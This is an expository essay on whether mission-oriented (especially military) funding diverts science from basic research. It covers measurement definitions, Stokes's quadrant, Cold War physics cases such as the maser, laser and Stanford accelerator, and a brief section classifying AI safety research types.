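# How mission-oriented funding affects the balance between basic and applied research

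## Basic, applied and mission-oriented research: what the words mean and how they are measured

Mission-oriented funding is research money that a sponsor gives to advance a practical goal of its own, such as defence, health, energy or a commercial product. Armed forces, health ministries, intelligence agencies and companies all fund science this way, and much of their money goes to university scientists who see their own work as a search for understanding. Since the Second World War, scholars have disagreed over whether such money changes what those scientists do, as the historian Paul Forman believed it had in American physics, or mostly pays for fundamental work they wanted to do anyway. Part of the disagreement comes from the words "basic" and "applied". Their official definitions depend on a researcher's purpose, which outsiders cannot observe directly, and people use the same two words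 to describe several different changes in a field.

### The official definitions

Statistical offices in many countries count research by the definitions in the *Frascati Manual 2015*, the research statistics handbook of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The manual defines basic research as experimental or theoretical work done primarily to learn about the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but with a specific practical aim. A third category, experimental development, draws on existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the statistical office of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), repeats the first two definitions in its *Glossary*.

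Two projects can therefore involve similar laboratory work and fall into different categories. *Activity Type Definitions*, a sheet that Brigham Young University uses to classify its research, lists a study of how molecules behave under heat and cold as basic, but a study of how particular substances behave under the same conditions, in search of longer-lasting road surfaces, as applied. Since purpose is hard to check, the OECD suggests also asking how soon the project is likely to give usable results and how wide a range of fields could use them. It acknowledges that some projects span more than one category and that the same staff sometimes do all three kinds of work.

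The OECD also divides basic research into two kinds. Pure basic research is done to gain knowledge for its own sake. Oriented basic research has no specific use in view, but is expected to produce a broad base of knowledge for solving known or foreseeable problems, such as how to save energy. Much of what mission sponsors call basic research is of this second kind. The US Defense Department's definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition of basic research* (2012), excludes work with specific products or processes in mind, but ties the eligible fields to "long-term national security needs". A sponsor may have a fairly clear application in mind even when the scientist has none. Arthur Laufer, in an essay of about 1970, described a biologist who took Navy money to study the sweat glands of Aboriginal Australians. The biologist considered this basic research, while the Navy hoped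 that studying people who perspire very little might help it control water vapour in cramped undersea quarters.

The Pentagon sorts its research budget by numbered codes. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* lists 6.1 as basic research, 6.2 as applied research, and 6.3 to 6.8 as technology development, prototypes, systems, management and software. The latest amounts come from *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), published by the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called. The shares in the last column are calculated from those amounts.

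| Fiscal year | Basic research (6.1) | Applied research (6.2) | Basic as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $2.68 billion | $6.23 billion | 30% |
| 2026, total | $2.40 billion | $7.94 billion | 23% |
| 2027, request | $2.14 billion | $6.09 billion | 26% |

The 2027 row is a proposal, and such proposals do not reliably predict final funding. For 2026, the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025) requested $2.27 billion for basic research and $6.02 billion for applied research. The department received more than it requested for both, particularly for applied research.

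Basic research is about 1% of the $210.4 billion that the Pentagon classifies as research, development, test and evaluation in 2026. That share depends on the denominator, because $69 billion of the total is operational system development (code 6.7), which NCSES's *Department of Defense research, development, test, and evaluation categorization* excludes from research and development.

### Bush's sequence and Stokes's table

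The modern argument against steering basic research toward practical goals goes back to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the US government's wartime science office. In *Science The Endless Frontier*, his report to the president on postwar science, Bush (1945) wrote that "basic research is performed without thought of practical ends." Such research builds what he called scientific capital, and practical applications draw on it, often in ways nobody could have predicted. He therefore called basic research the "pacemaker" of technological progress and wanted government to fund it in universities, where scientists could choose their own subjects.

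A committee under Isaiah Bowman, the president of Johns Hopkins University, warned in an appendix to Bush's report that under pressure for immediate results, "applied research invariably drives out pure" unless deliberate policies guard against it. The warning is usually credited to Bush himself. The committee thought this had just happened during the war, and it considered part of science's wartime success unhealthy because scientists had achieved it by disrupting the pure research on which later applications would depend. People tend to omit the condition about deliberate policies when they cite the sentence, but it weakens the claim considerably, because it shows that the committee believed sponsors could prevent the damage.

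The political scientist Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, compared the warning to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. He objected to the assumption behind it, that all research lies on one line from basic to applied. If that were so, every step towards use would be a step away from understanding, and mission-oriented funding would do harm by definition. Stokes could find no single place on that line for Louis Pasteur, who belonged at both ends because he founded a branch of biology while working on spoiled wine, sick silkworms and rabies. Stokes replaced the line with two separate questions.

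| | No practical use in mind | Practical use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr, on the structure of the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | Stokes gave this cell no name, but said it is "not empty" | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison, on electric lighting) |

On this table, a scientist can move right, toward practical use, without moving down, away from fundamental understanding. Stokes gave the example of Irving Langmuir, who became curious about the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric manufactured, worked out their physics, won a Nobel Prize for it and laid the basis for the company's patents. Bush had noticed something similar when he described much government science as intermediate, with practical goals and long fundamental investigations. Pasteur and Langmuir show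 that some research belongs in the upper right cell, but the table can't settle where a given sponsor's money will go, and most mission money may still end up in Edison's cell.

### Grants, contracts and calls

Sponsors attach different conditions to their funding, and these are easy to confuse with the mission itself. UIDP's *Rethinking How We Fund Science* (2026), which summarizes proposals by the philosopher Heather Douglas, describes mission-directed research as work on a clearly defined problem with coordinated teams, milestones and central management. Researchers give up some autonomy in return for stable funding. This is a fairly strict way to run a mission. A health ministry that lets cell biologists choose their own questions is also funding research for a practical purpose.

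Awards also differ in legal form. In the United States, the government uses a grant to support a public purpose and a contract to buy goods or services (Knott, Josephson and Lee, 2025, *The Impact of Federal R&D Contracts on Firms' R&D Productivity*). Under a cooperative agreement, the sponsor supports a goal, as with a grant, but takes a substantial part in the work. A research contract specifies what a scientist must deliver, while a grant supports a project that remains her own.

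Funding also differs in who chooses the topic. In a targeted call, the funder names a subject and invites proposals on it, while an investigator-initiated grant starts from the researcher's own idea. A targeted call can lead to a grant or a contract, so neither the type of call nor the type of award is very informative on its own. Contracts can also work much like grants in practice. After 1946, as Laufer recounts, the US Office of Naval Research funded universities through contracts, which were formally purchases, but it invited unsolicited proposals, asked for little reporting and accepted a paper in a scientific journal as the main product.

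### Four outcomes and how to measure them

A claim that mission funding "shifts" research may be about what scientists study, how fundamental their work is, how much they produce, or who remains in the field. These can change independently. For example, a chemist may switch from one material to another while doing equally fundamental work.

For topic, the usual tool is text similarity. A program turns the words of a scientist's abstracts into a list of numbers, one list for the years before the award and one for the years after, and calculates how closely the lists agree. Knott and colleagues use a relative of this method for firms. They count a firm's patents in each technical class and take the cosine distance between one year's counts, *a*, and the next year's, *b*:

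distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A firm with eight patents in radar and two in optics one year, and two and eight the next, scores 1 − 32/68, or about 0.53. If it goes from eight and two to sixteen and four, it scores zero, although its output has doubled. It would also score zero if it dropped the theory of radar for the manufacture of radar sets and both fell in the same class. So the measure detects a change of subject but not a change in quantity or depth. Text similarity has a further weakness, which is that it can register a change when scientists have only relabelled the same work in the sponsor's language.

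Depth is the hardest of the four to measure. Some analysts grade journals from applied to basic and give each paper its journal's level, which treats everything in a journal as equally fundamental. Others count citations, which show that later researchers used a paper. But citations take years to accumulate, and a handy technique can collect more of them than a deep result. Citations from patents to papers are a closer measure of practical use, though a paper that inventors cite may also be excellent basic research, as many in Pasteur's cell would be.

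Counts of papers and patents measure research output only to the extent that people publish their results and file for patents. The OECD notes that governments sometimes restrict the publication even of basic research for national security, and that businesses protect results by secrecy. Willingness to patent also differs. Among the firms that Knott and colleagues studied, those without federal contracts filed 0.54 patents per million dollars of research spending, while federal contractors filed 0.40. This gap may reflect secrecy as much as any difference in invention.

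Measuring the last outcome requires career records of who takes a degree, who gets a post and who still publishes ten years later. A scientist who stops publishing may have quit, or may have moved to classified or company work in the same field. Students put off by the available topics leave no record at all.

Knott and colleagues' results show why changes in technical class and changes in citations should be treated as separate measures. After a first federal contract, firms' patents moved further from their earlier technical classes, but citations to those patents did not change significantly. The claim that federal money changed the research would be true by the first measure but unsupported by the second.

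### Selection and treatment

Suppose that 70% of the papers by defence-funded scientists are applied, compared with 35% of those by their unfunded colleagues. The 35-percentage-point gap may reflect a treatment effect, which is a change that the money itself caused, or a selection effect, where the sponsor picked people who already did applied work.

Data from before the award help to separate the two. If the funded group was at 60% and the unfunded group at 30%, then 30 of the 35 points existed before the award. The funded group rose by ten points and the unfunded group by five, so the estimated effect of the money is five points. Economists call this difference in differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the money, which nobody can fully check.

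Knott and colleagues study publicly traded American firms between 2001 and 2021, comparing those that won a first federal contract with those that had none, or none yet. They measure the stock-market value of a firm's new patents per dollar of the previous year's research spending. Before the first contract, the groups showed no detectable difference in trend. Afterwards, the contractors did better on this measure, and the gap widened for about fifteen years. That supports a treatment effect, though an agency that was good at picking firms about to change direction could produce a similar pattern. The study also concerns commercial value, so its method carries over to the balance between basic and applied work, but its result does not.

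### Shares, amounts and displacement

Even a clean treatment effect leaves open whether basic research has lost anything, because its share of spending can fall while the amount spent on it rises. For example, a field might spend 100 a year, 80 of it on basic research, before a mission sponsor adds another 200, 70 of it for basic research. Basic spending then rises from 80 to 150, while its share of the total falls from 80% to 50%.

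Now suppose that the field has 100 scientists, 80 of them doing basic research, and cannot find more. If the same fall in share applies to their time, 50 still do basic research and 30 have moved to applied problems. The extra money has bought higher salaries and better equipment, but the basic work of those 30 people no longer happens. This is displacement, in which applied work replaces basic work that scientists would otherwise have done. Most fields lie somewhere between the two cases. Because a new scientist takes years to train, a sudden increase in funding carries more risk of displacement than a slow one. The risk is greater still when training stops, as the Bowman committee reported that it virtually had during the war.

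Basic spending also depends on how the first sponsor reacts to the new money. If it withdraws its 100, basic spending drops to 70, below where it began, even though no scientist has been lured away. The Bowman committee also worried that federal aid might discourage private donors.

The committee based its claim that pure science was declining on a falling share of research spending. According to estimates in Bush's report, research spending by American industry and government, almost all of it applied, rose from $140 million in 1930 to $309 million in 1940. Spending by universities, colleges and endowed institutes rose from about $25 million to $35.5 million. The academic share of the total therefore fell from roughly 15% to 10%, even though the amount grew by about 40%. Spending by the endowed institutes did fall, from $5.2 million to $4.5 million. Apart from that, these figures show that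 applied research grew faster than pure research, but not that it drove pure research out.

### Where AI safety research falls

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, so nearly all of it is done with a practical use in mind and belongs on the right-hand side of Stokes's table. A project on that side belongs in Pasteur's cell if it also seeks fundamental understanding, and otherwise in Edison's.

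The theory of learned goals concerns how a system can come out of training with aims that its designers never specified. It is use-inspired basic research, with results that may be years from any product and would apply to many kinds of system. A mathematician who studied the same learning process with no thought of harm would be in Bohr's cell. Interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute, is often use-inspired basic research too. It belongs in Edison's cell when a team wants only a working alarm for one model and does not care why it works.

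Robustness testing looks for inputs that make a system fail. Testing that produces a list of failures for the developer to fix is applied research. If the testers go on to explain why the same failure appears in systems that different companies trained on different data, their work moves into Pasteur's cell, perhaps without any change in funding. Work on product safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons, usually belongs in Edison's cell, and the OECD's definitions often class it as experimental development. Routinely adjusting an existing filter for a new product does not count as research and development.

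## The view that mission money diverts science from fundamental questions

The Bowman committee feared that applied research would drive out pure research. In *Behind quantum electronics* (1987), an article on American physics between 1940 and 1960, Paul Forman argued that military money instead determined which parts of physics would grow, while physicists went on describing their work as pure science and many of them believed it. Carson, Kojevnikov and Trischler write in *The Forman Thesis* (2011) that this argument has influenced historians of American science as much as Forman's earlier work on quantum physics influenced historians of science in Germany.

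### Forman's argument

Forman looked first at how much money physics received and then at where it came from. In a lecture on postwar physics, the historian David Kaiser (2020) said that American funding for basic physics research grew by a factor of 25 over about 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. Defence-related agencies supplied 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Both figures include the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a nominally civilian agency responsible for the nuclear weapons complex, so they are not shares for the Defense Department alone. The share rose even though the National Science Foundation, a fully civilian source of research money, was created in 1950.

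These percentages show that physics depended on defence agencies, but not that the agencies diverted it from fundamental questions, because the money was for basic research. Kaiser describes it as support for open-ended work, often at universities, that was not meant to build specific devices. A sponsor could in principle supply 98% of a field's money without changing the questions its researchers study. The argument therefore also depends on what physicists did with the money.

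Forman's argument here begins with the war, as da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov (2019) summarize it in *Convergence in Cold War Physics*. Physicists came out of the wartime projects with new equipment and a new ethos. These, together with the scale of military support, helped determine which questions they considered important and which they thought they could answer. A professor who had learned to handle microwaves while working on radar, and who knew an agency that would pay him to continue, did not need to be ordered to study them. The influence extended to unclassified projects, which were often the publicly visible part of much larger defence projects that used the same equipment in the same laboratory.

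The last step in Forman's argument concerned how physicists saw themselves. Wang (1995), in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, quotes his judgement that they had only "the illusion of autonomy" and were "far more used by rather than using American society." The slides for Kaiser's lecture, *Cold War Classroom* (2020), include a harsher line from Forman's article, that physicists "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had."

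On this account, physicists freely chose their projects from a range that the armed forces had already narrowed. The historian Daniel Kevles replied that physics had diversified and that most physicists welcomed it.

Forman's wording conflates the sponsor's purpose with the character of the work. He may be right about why the AEC paid for physics without being right that the physics was scarcely fundamental. Particle accelerators illustrate the difference. Kaiser quotes a 1951 AEC memo that based the number of accelerators to build on the number of nuclear physicists available, at five physicists per machine. In 1948 the commission had overruled its advisers, who saw a scientific need for only one very large accelerator, and built two to protect physicists' morale. By 1953, three quarters of the physicists who had completed doctorates with AEC support were taking jobs with the AEC. The machines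 clearly helped the commission train and keep physicists, but the physicists used them to discover new particles, which is basic research by any of the official definitions.

### The maser and the laser

Forman's main case was quantum electronics, the field that grew up around the maser and the laser. A maser amplifies microwaves. Its operator puts molecules into a higher-energy state, and passing radiation then triggers them to release that energy as more radiation of the same frequency. A laser does the same with light. Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light* recounts that Einstein laid out the physical basis in 1917. The central idea was therefore 37 years old when Charles Townes and his colleagues at Columbia University got the first maser working in 1954. Their contribution was largely a device, which they could build partly because of the skills and technology that physicists had acquired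 in wartime radar work.

In the laser's early history, military funders sometimes approached physicists first. According to Bromberg (1988), in *The Birth of the Laser*, a staff member of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research went to Townes and other senior Columbia physicists early in 1957 to suggest that they try masers at shorter wavelengths. That September, Townes worked through the equations and realized that visible light would probably be easier than infrared. He applied to the same Air Force office in July 1958, and the money came quickly. While he was negotiating, the Office of Naval Research asked him to organize a conference on the technological uses of the field. Two IBM physicists who attended, Peter Sorokin and Mirek Stevenson, had already picked out suitable materials for a laser, but the conference made them hurry, and they dropped their other work to concentrate on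 it.

The military then funded laser research, partly for weapons. Gordon Gould, a Columbia graduate student with his own design for a laser, left without finishing his degree and joined TRG, a small company that earned most of its income from contract research. TRG asked the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) for $300,000. ARPA, which was interested in beam weapons among other things, gave it $999,000 for a secret programme. Physics Today's *How the military responded to the laser* quotes a contemporary who found "scarcely an Air Force, Army [or] Navy agency" that was not supporting laser work or talking about it.

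All this fits Forman's account well. Theodore Maiman is only a partial exception. He built the first laser in 1960 at Hughes Research Laboratories on company funds, although his supervisor doubted that ruby would work. But he had just designed a ruby maser for the Army's Signal Corps, and his first laser used a ruby left over from maser experiments. Military projects were so common in the field that it is hard to find anyone whose work shows what physicists would have done without them.

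Researchers racing to build a laser could also study how it worked. At Bell Telephone Laboratories, Ali Javan chose gases because their simplicity made the physical processes easier to study. He and William Bennett were as interested in explaining those processes as in producing a laser beam. John Sanders, who was visiting Bell for less than a year, used trial and error instead. Javan's work belongs in Pasteur's cell of Stokes's table and Sanders's is closer to Edison's, although both men worked at Bell and wanted to build a laser.

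### MIT, Stanford and the oceans

Whereas Forman studied a field of physics, Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, studied two universities, MIT and Stanford, which let him trace military money to buildings, courses and jobs. The armed forces paid for whole new university-run laboratories, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for air defence and Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory for communications and countermeasures. *Science policy and the Cold War*, a review of the book, quotes Leslie's claim that military technologies determined the critical problems for a generation, as well as "where they went to work, and what they did when they got there."

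Leslie acknowledged that MIT had used the money to build highly regarded engineering programmes, but he thought the result was a model of engineering education that followed the needs of the national security state. At the Stanford Electronics Laboratories, nearly all the faculty and a third of the students held security clearances by 1966. William Rambo, who defended the laboratories' contracts, cited this to show that the work was not very secret. It also shows that many students were training in laboratories that routinely worked for the armed forces.

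The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) changed direction more clearly than any other organization in Leslie's chapter on the campus protests. Stanford founded it in 1946 to do commercial research for the region's businesses, but commercial clients didn't bring in enough money. A new director sought military contracts, and within a few years annual contract revenue rose from $2 million to $10 million. By 1965, government contracts brought in 82% of SRI's revenue, and 78% of that was military, or about 64% of the total. Military money certainly diverted SRI's research, but from one kind of applied work to another. Showing that basic research suffered would require evidence that scientists gave up basic projects to join SRI, or that Stanford dropped basic projects.

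Naomi Oreskes makes a similar case about American oceanography in *Science on a Mission* (2021). The Navy needed to know how sound travels through deep water because ships and submarines use sound to detect one another. Physical oceanography, which studies the ocean's temperature, currents and structure, advanced greatly with Navy funding, while marine biology received much less attention. Oreskes argues that oceanographers came to treat the sea mainly as a medium for sound and submarines, and much less as a habitat for animals.

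### The Stanford contracts

Stanton Glantz and Norm Albers had more direct evidence. With other members of a student-initiated workshop, they examined every Defense Department contract active at Stanford on 9 February 1971. There were 96 research contracts, worth $12.6 million, and 15 development contracts, worth $1.5 million. They published their results in *Science* in 1974 as *Department of Defense R & D in the University*, which the website Science and Revolution reprints.

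The students compared investigators' accounts of their projects with the short descriptions that military project monitors had filed in the Defense Documentation Center. The two often differed sharply. William Spicer was studying amorphous semiconductors, solids without a crystal's regular arrangement of atoms, because fundamental questions about their electronic structure were still open. The Army's description linked the same work to the light-sensitive materials in night-vision devices. Spicer called this a misstatement of the facts. He later granted that his work might contribute to night vision, but thought it no more likely to do so than work supported by civilian agencies. John Dawson, the chief scientist of the Army Research Office, told the students that whether research is basic depends on who is judging it.

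The Pentagon explained the mismatch by saying that its agencies did not ask professors to state the military relevance of their proposals, but did use the monitors' descriptions to screen projects. Congress had also demanded proof of relevance through the Mansfield Amendment, but Glantz and Albers did not think the monitors had made up the connections afterwards to satisfy it. Most of the contracts were older than the amendment, and the two researchers could match all but six to a military research objective. This matching is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Air Force and Navy arranged their objectives by broad scientific discipline, and Glantz and Albers made educated guesses for the Army contracts.

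The selection procedure is better evidence. Outside referees judged a proposal's scientific merit, scientists at a military laboratory judged whether the results would help their own work, and the department funded it only if both approved. The department received between four and ten times as many proposals as it could fund, most of them unsolicited, so it did not need to tell anyone what to study. Sometimes it wanted only a by-product of the research. The Navy, for example, supported a superconducting accelerator at Stanford because the refrigeration technique was expected to improve radar and shipboard electronics, although most of the physics had no apparent military application.

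Glantz and Albers concluded that each project proceeded objectively, but that the availability of money biased scientists' choice of projects. Their evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. They compared two descriptions of funded work, but did not examine what the same scientists had done before or what the unsuccessful applicants did next. The department had so many proposals to choose from that it could have assembled a militarily useful set of projects without any professor changing subject. Such a selection effect could still reshape a field, but only if the rejected applicants failed to find money elsewhere.

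### What scientists would have studied instead

The claim that military money diverted physics depends on where physics would otherwise have gone, which no archive records. Forman inferred the diversion from the close fit between what physicists worked on and what the armed forces needed. The fit is real, but it would also appear if agencies had funded the useful part of what physicists already wanted to do. Kaiser calls the analysis "dollar determinism" and objects that it does not explain how a patron's money shapes ideas.

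Leslie offers a partial explanation, since students could learn to work by a sponsor's priorities in laboratories and courses. According to the review of his book, its basic caution is that military priorities pushed research in directions a more traditional university would not have chosen. But there was never a traditional university with Cold War budgets and no Cold War sponsor to compare with. Oreskes's contrast between physical oceanography and marine biology has the advantage of staying within one science. It shows which subject the Navy favoured, but not that biologists would have done better without the Navy, because marine biology's share of a growing budget could shrink without its funding falling.

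Some of the sponsors were more confident. Three Pentagon research officials told the Stanford students that without the department's interest, laser physics would not have had as much support there, and theoretical statistics could not have developed in the same areas. The officials knew the programmes well, but they also had reason to tell Congress that the money made a difference. Their claim is also about which topics researchers pursued, and statisticians with a different sponsor might have worked on other problems that were no more fundamental.

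The strength of Forman's argument depends on what would have replaced defence funding. If the defence agencies had withdrawn in 1949 and nobody had replaced them, academic physics would have kept 4% of its research funds. There would likely have been far fewer physicists, and probably less basic research in total. The argument is much stronger if the alternative is a civilian agency spending similar sums, as Bush had wanted. The National Science Foundation was supposed to be such an agency, but its small budget still limited it in the mid-1950s.

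The Soviet Union offers a partial check. In 1955 the Soviet physicist Alexander Prokhorov presented a theory of the maser at a conference in England, surprising Townes, who already had one working. Prokhorov and his colleague Nikolai Basov came from a school of physicists who studied all kinds of oscillations, and they understood the device differently from the Americans. Their work can't show whether physics would have reached the maser without military sponsors, because, as da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov stress, the Cold War had militarized Soviet physics too. The Soviet case is stronger evidence against the idea that practical sponsorship crowds out theory. In the 1930s Alexander Andronov, of the same school, developed a general mathematics of self-sustaining oscillations. The work had begun with the analysis of radio devices, which the Soviet state prized, and physicists later applied it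 to chemistry and biology.

Kaiser's research on teaching comes closer to a proper comparison. In the 1930s, oral examiners at Caltech asked students what happens when someone measures a quantum system, and what the uncertainty principle implies for explanation in physics. By the 1950s, students there were advising one another to memorize stock problems, a change that resembles the retreat from fundamental questions Forman described. Kaiser found no correlation, however, between the style of a department's quantum mechanics course and where its students got jobs. Class size did make a difference. In the mid-1950s, graduate courses that gave about 13% of their material to questions of interpretation averaged 13 students, while those that gave under 3% averaged 39. Western European universities faced little pressure from enrolments after the war, and their textbooks continued to discuss philosophical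 questions. In Britain and Canada, both enrolments and textbooks were similar to those in America.

The loss is narrower than the one Forman alleged, since students can learn to do basic research without discussing what quantum theory means. But it still affected research. In the mid-1950s, a committee at Berkeley decided that a physicist working on the foundations of quantum field theory would not be particularly valuable to the department, because his subject did not readily supply thesis topics for its many graduate students.

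Defence agencies helped to increase class sizes, and the federal education act that followed the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, restricted its aid to fields that counted as useful for defence. Military money may therefore have turned physicists away from foundational questions by increasing the number of students, without changing anyone's choice of project. Comparing scientists' papers before and after a grant would miss this effect, because students who never encountered those questions would have no earlier work on them to abandon.

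## The view that mission money pays for fundamental research

In *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), Daniel Kevles replied to Forman's claim of diversion by arguing that physics "flourished" under its defence patrons, though he acknowledged how much it depended on them. By the late 1940s the federal government was spending about a billion dollars a year on research and development, mainly through the Defense Department and the AEC, and the Korean War raised that spending permanently. The money supported high-energy particle physics as well as fields with direct military uses, such as quantum electronics and microelectronics. Kevles called the result a diversification of physics.

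He also rejected the idea that physics had a true course that sponsors could divert it from. Physicists had changed subjects before the postwar money arrived, often for scientific reasons. Galison (1988), in *Physics Between War and Peace*, describes how Harvard planned its postwar expansion in late 1944, before the Office of Naval Research existed. The physicist Edwin Kemble told the planning panel that his department's old speciality, spectroscopy, was giving diminishing returns because its main problems "have largely been solved." He wanted theorists for solid-state physics and above all for nuclear physics, which he considered the most interesting field. Military sponsors would soon pay for work in both fields, but Kemble had intellectual reasons for choosing them. He also mentioned atomic energy and national safety, so his plans can't show what physicists would have wanted without the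 war.

Wang sums up Kevles's view of the relationship between physicists and the state as "mutual dependence". Civilian scientists advised the government on weapons, gained access to the White House through a Science Advisory Committee in 1951 and helped to speed up the missile programme. According to La Vie des idées (2022), Kevles held that physicists still controlled their intellectual programme. They could have done so even if national security was the government's only reason for funding them.

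### Why the Navy paid for research with no stated use

In 1946, the government authorized the Office of Naval Research (ONR) to "plan, foster, and encourage scientific research" because research was important to future naval power and national security, according to Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*. This broad mandate tied science in general to the Navy's strength without requiring each project to lead to a weapon. In the 1950s, half of ONR's research and development money went to nonmilitary research, mostly at universities, according to Physics Today's *Cold War science* (2016).

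In return, the Navy could expect trained people. The war had shown that physicists who normally did pure research could build radar and bombs when they had to, and Kemble made this argument at Harvard. He added that pure science attracted the best people and returned more on the investment. ONR helped universities rebuild their graduate programmes after the war, which would supply such people for the next emergency. It could also hope for useful techniques. When it later offered to sponsor a large accelerator at Stanford, it cited its interest in the machine's electronics.

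The third return was American scientific leadership. James Killian, a former president of MIT and President Eisenhower's first science adviser, described it as an essential contribution to national security in *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts* (1982). He praised ONR's "benign sponsorship", which respected academic freedom and let universities choose their own students, including foreigners. He thought the defence agencies got more from universities when they avoided unnecessary rules and secrecy. A sponsor that wants skilled physicists and scientific leadership has little reason to dictate topics, because almost any good physics will provide both.

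The many security clearances at the Stanford Electronics Laboratories suggest that the line between open and secret work was less clear than Killian implied. He wrote that practically all universities banned secret work from their campuses after the war.

Physicists' private comments about their sponsors are better evidence that ONR supervised research lightly. By the mid-1950s Stanford had built four linear electron accelerators with ONR money, and Robert Hofstadter used the third to study how electrons scatter, work that won him a Nobel Prize in 1961. Wang found that when Hofstadter's colleagues sought money for a much larger machine, they were willing to take it from any agency but privately preferred ONR because it gave universities more autonomy. Scientists complained that the AEC managed their projects too closely and imposed too much red tape.

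### The Stanford accelerator

Electrons lose a lot of energy as radiation when a machine bends their path into a circle, so Stanford's physicists proposed to accelerate them in a straight line two miles long. In April 1957 they asked the AEC, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation for $78 million to build the machine and $14 million a year to run it. Their proposal offered little justification for the machine apart from its value to particle physics. According to Wang, they apparently assumed that the government would support large accelerators for their own sake.

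Physicists also decided how powerful the machine should be, which was the main scientific question. Stanford wanted to start at 15 billion electronvolts (BeV) and be able to expand to 45. On a government-appointed panel reviewing the field, Hans Bethe objected that 7 BeV was the highest energy at which anyone could be sure of finding something interesting. I. I. Rabi thought the whole project exceeded what physics needed. The Stanford group admitted it had no specific scientific case for 45 BeV, but replied that physicists had often used instruments in ways nobody had planned. The panel recommended a starting energy of 10 BeV. None of Stanford's arguments to the panel appealed to the Cold War.

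Outside the panel, the Cold War was often decisive. At a White House meeting in March 1960, the budget director opposed asking Congress for the money that year. George Kistiakowsky, who had succeeded Killian as science adviser, answered that national prestige was at stake, and those present agreed to take the project further. A year later, President Kennedy noticed on charts of the world's accelerators that an American machine of 12.5 BeV was shown beside a Soviet one of 50 BeV. Officials hurried to explain that the American machine was better in other respects. Congress approved the Stanford accelerator in September 1961, when its estimated cost was $114 million, and the university kept control of its design and construction. The accelerator was working by 1966, and physicists used it to discover the tau lepton, a heavier relative of the electron, and to find strong evidence for quarks,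 the particles inside protons and neutrons.

Stanford's physicists therefore got a machine for fundamental research and considerable freedom in how they built it. This fits Kevles's account, though Wang considers the episode limited support for it. He also notes that scientists seem to have felt less dependent on the military after Sputnik than in the years Forman and Kevles studied.

The accelerator is weaker evidence about sponsors who need a particular device. Prestige is an unusual mission, because a country shows that it leads the world in physics by doing excellent physics. A navy that wants quieter submarines may be satisfied with an engine mounting that works, even if no one understands why. The armed forces also did not end up sponsoring the accelerator. ONR wanted it, but the Defense Department's leaders were wary of such a large project without direct military relevance, and the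 budget bureau gave it to the AEC. Eisenhower also worried about associating it with the military.

The physicist Eugene Wigner warned that the accelerator would draw too many young scientists into particle physics and leave too few for military research, roughly the opposite of what Forman later described. Kennedy's budget director, David Bell, worried that money spent on expanding particle physics would not be available to other sciences. If the accelerator displaced anything, it may have been defence work or another kind of basic research.

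### Lasers against missiles

Nonlinear optics is a better test, because its early sponsors wanted a device. Historian Benjamin Wilson's *The Consultants* (2015) traces the field to the hope of shooting down nuclear missiles with lasers. AIP's *Light and Shadow* (2018) recounts that physicists including Nicolaas Bloembergen and Charles Townes studied that possibility in the early 1960s as consultants to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit adviser to the Pentagon. They had to work out how to produce enormously powerful pulses of light and send them through the atmosphere, so they had to study how very intense light affects matter.

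In ordinary light, the electric charges in a transparent material shift in proportion to the light's electric field, *E*. Intense light can also produce a response that depends on the square of the field:

response = *aE* + *bE*²

If the field oscillates as *E*₀ cos *ωt*, its square is ½*E*₀²(1 + cos 2*ωt*). The second term oscillates at twice the original frequency, so some crystals turn part of the red light passing through them into ultraviolet. Doubling the field doubles the linear part of the response but quadruples the quadratic part, so these effects are usually hard to see without a laser. Studying them reveals general facts about how light and matter interact, even if lasers never work as missile defenses.

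The consultants published much of this in open journals while continuing their classified work, and Bloembergen later won a Nobel Prize. Physics Today, describing Wilson's article, credits them with a new style of work that combined secret research for government contractors with open research at elite universities. Wilson thinks the usual idea of patronage explains this poorly, because the field did not come simply from government contracts or new technology. He puts more weight on a small circle of experts who moved between secret and open research and could turn a weapons problem into a fundamental one without a sponsor having to ask.

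Missile defence only partly explains the growth of nonlinear optics. Hecht notes in *Lasers and the Growth of Nonlinear Optics* that two Russian physicists observed a nonlinear effect in 1926, and that one of them, Sergey Vavilov, introduced the term "nonlinear optics" in 1944. Peter Franken realized what the laser would make possible during talks at an open meeting of the Optical Society of America in March 1961. Some version of the field would probably have appeared once physicists had lasers. This weakens both the claim that the Pentagon created nonlinear optics and the claim that it turned physicists away from what they would otherwise have studied.

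Wilson does not advocate the arrangement he describes. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), his later book argues that elite science advisers who supported nuclear arsenals as a deterrent aided the military-industrial complex and hampered disarmament. Access to power may have given these physicists more scientific freedom while making them less independent politically. Kevles's claim concerns their scientific freedom, while much of the moral criticism of Cold War physics concerns their political independence.

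### Devices and foundations in the same career

Forman based his case on quantum electronics, and Joan Bromberg tested it by re-examining that field along with quantum optics. In *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), she used physicists' papers to argue that the same people worked on military devices and fundamental problems at the same time. Her main example was Marlan Scully, who did applied work and also wrote extensively on the foundations of quantum theory. Bromberg found that each kind of research helped the other.

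This is a stronger reply than another list of discoveries, because if device work pushes out fundamental work, the careers of people who did a lot of device work should show it. Scully was also interested in the kind of question that disappeared from many crowded physics courses in the 1950s. His career would fall in more than one cell of Stokes's table.

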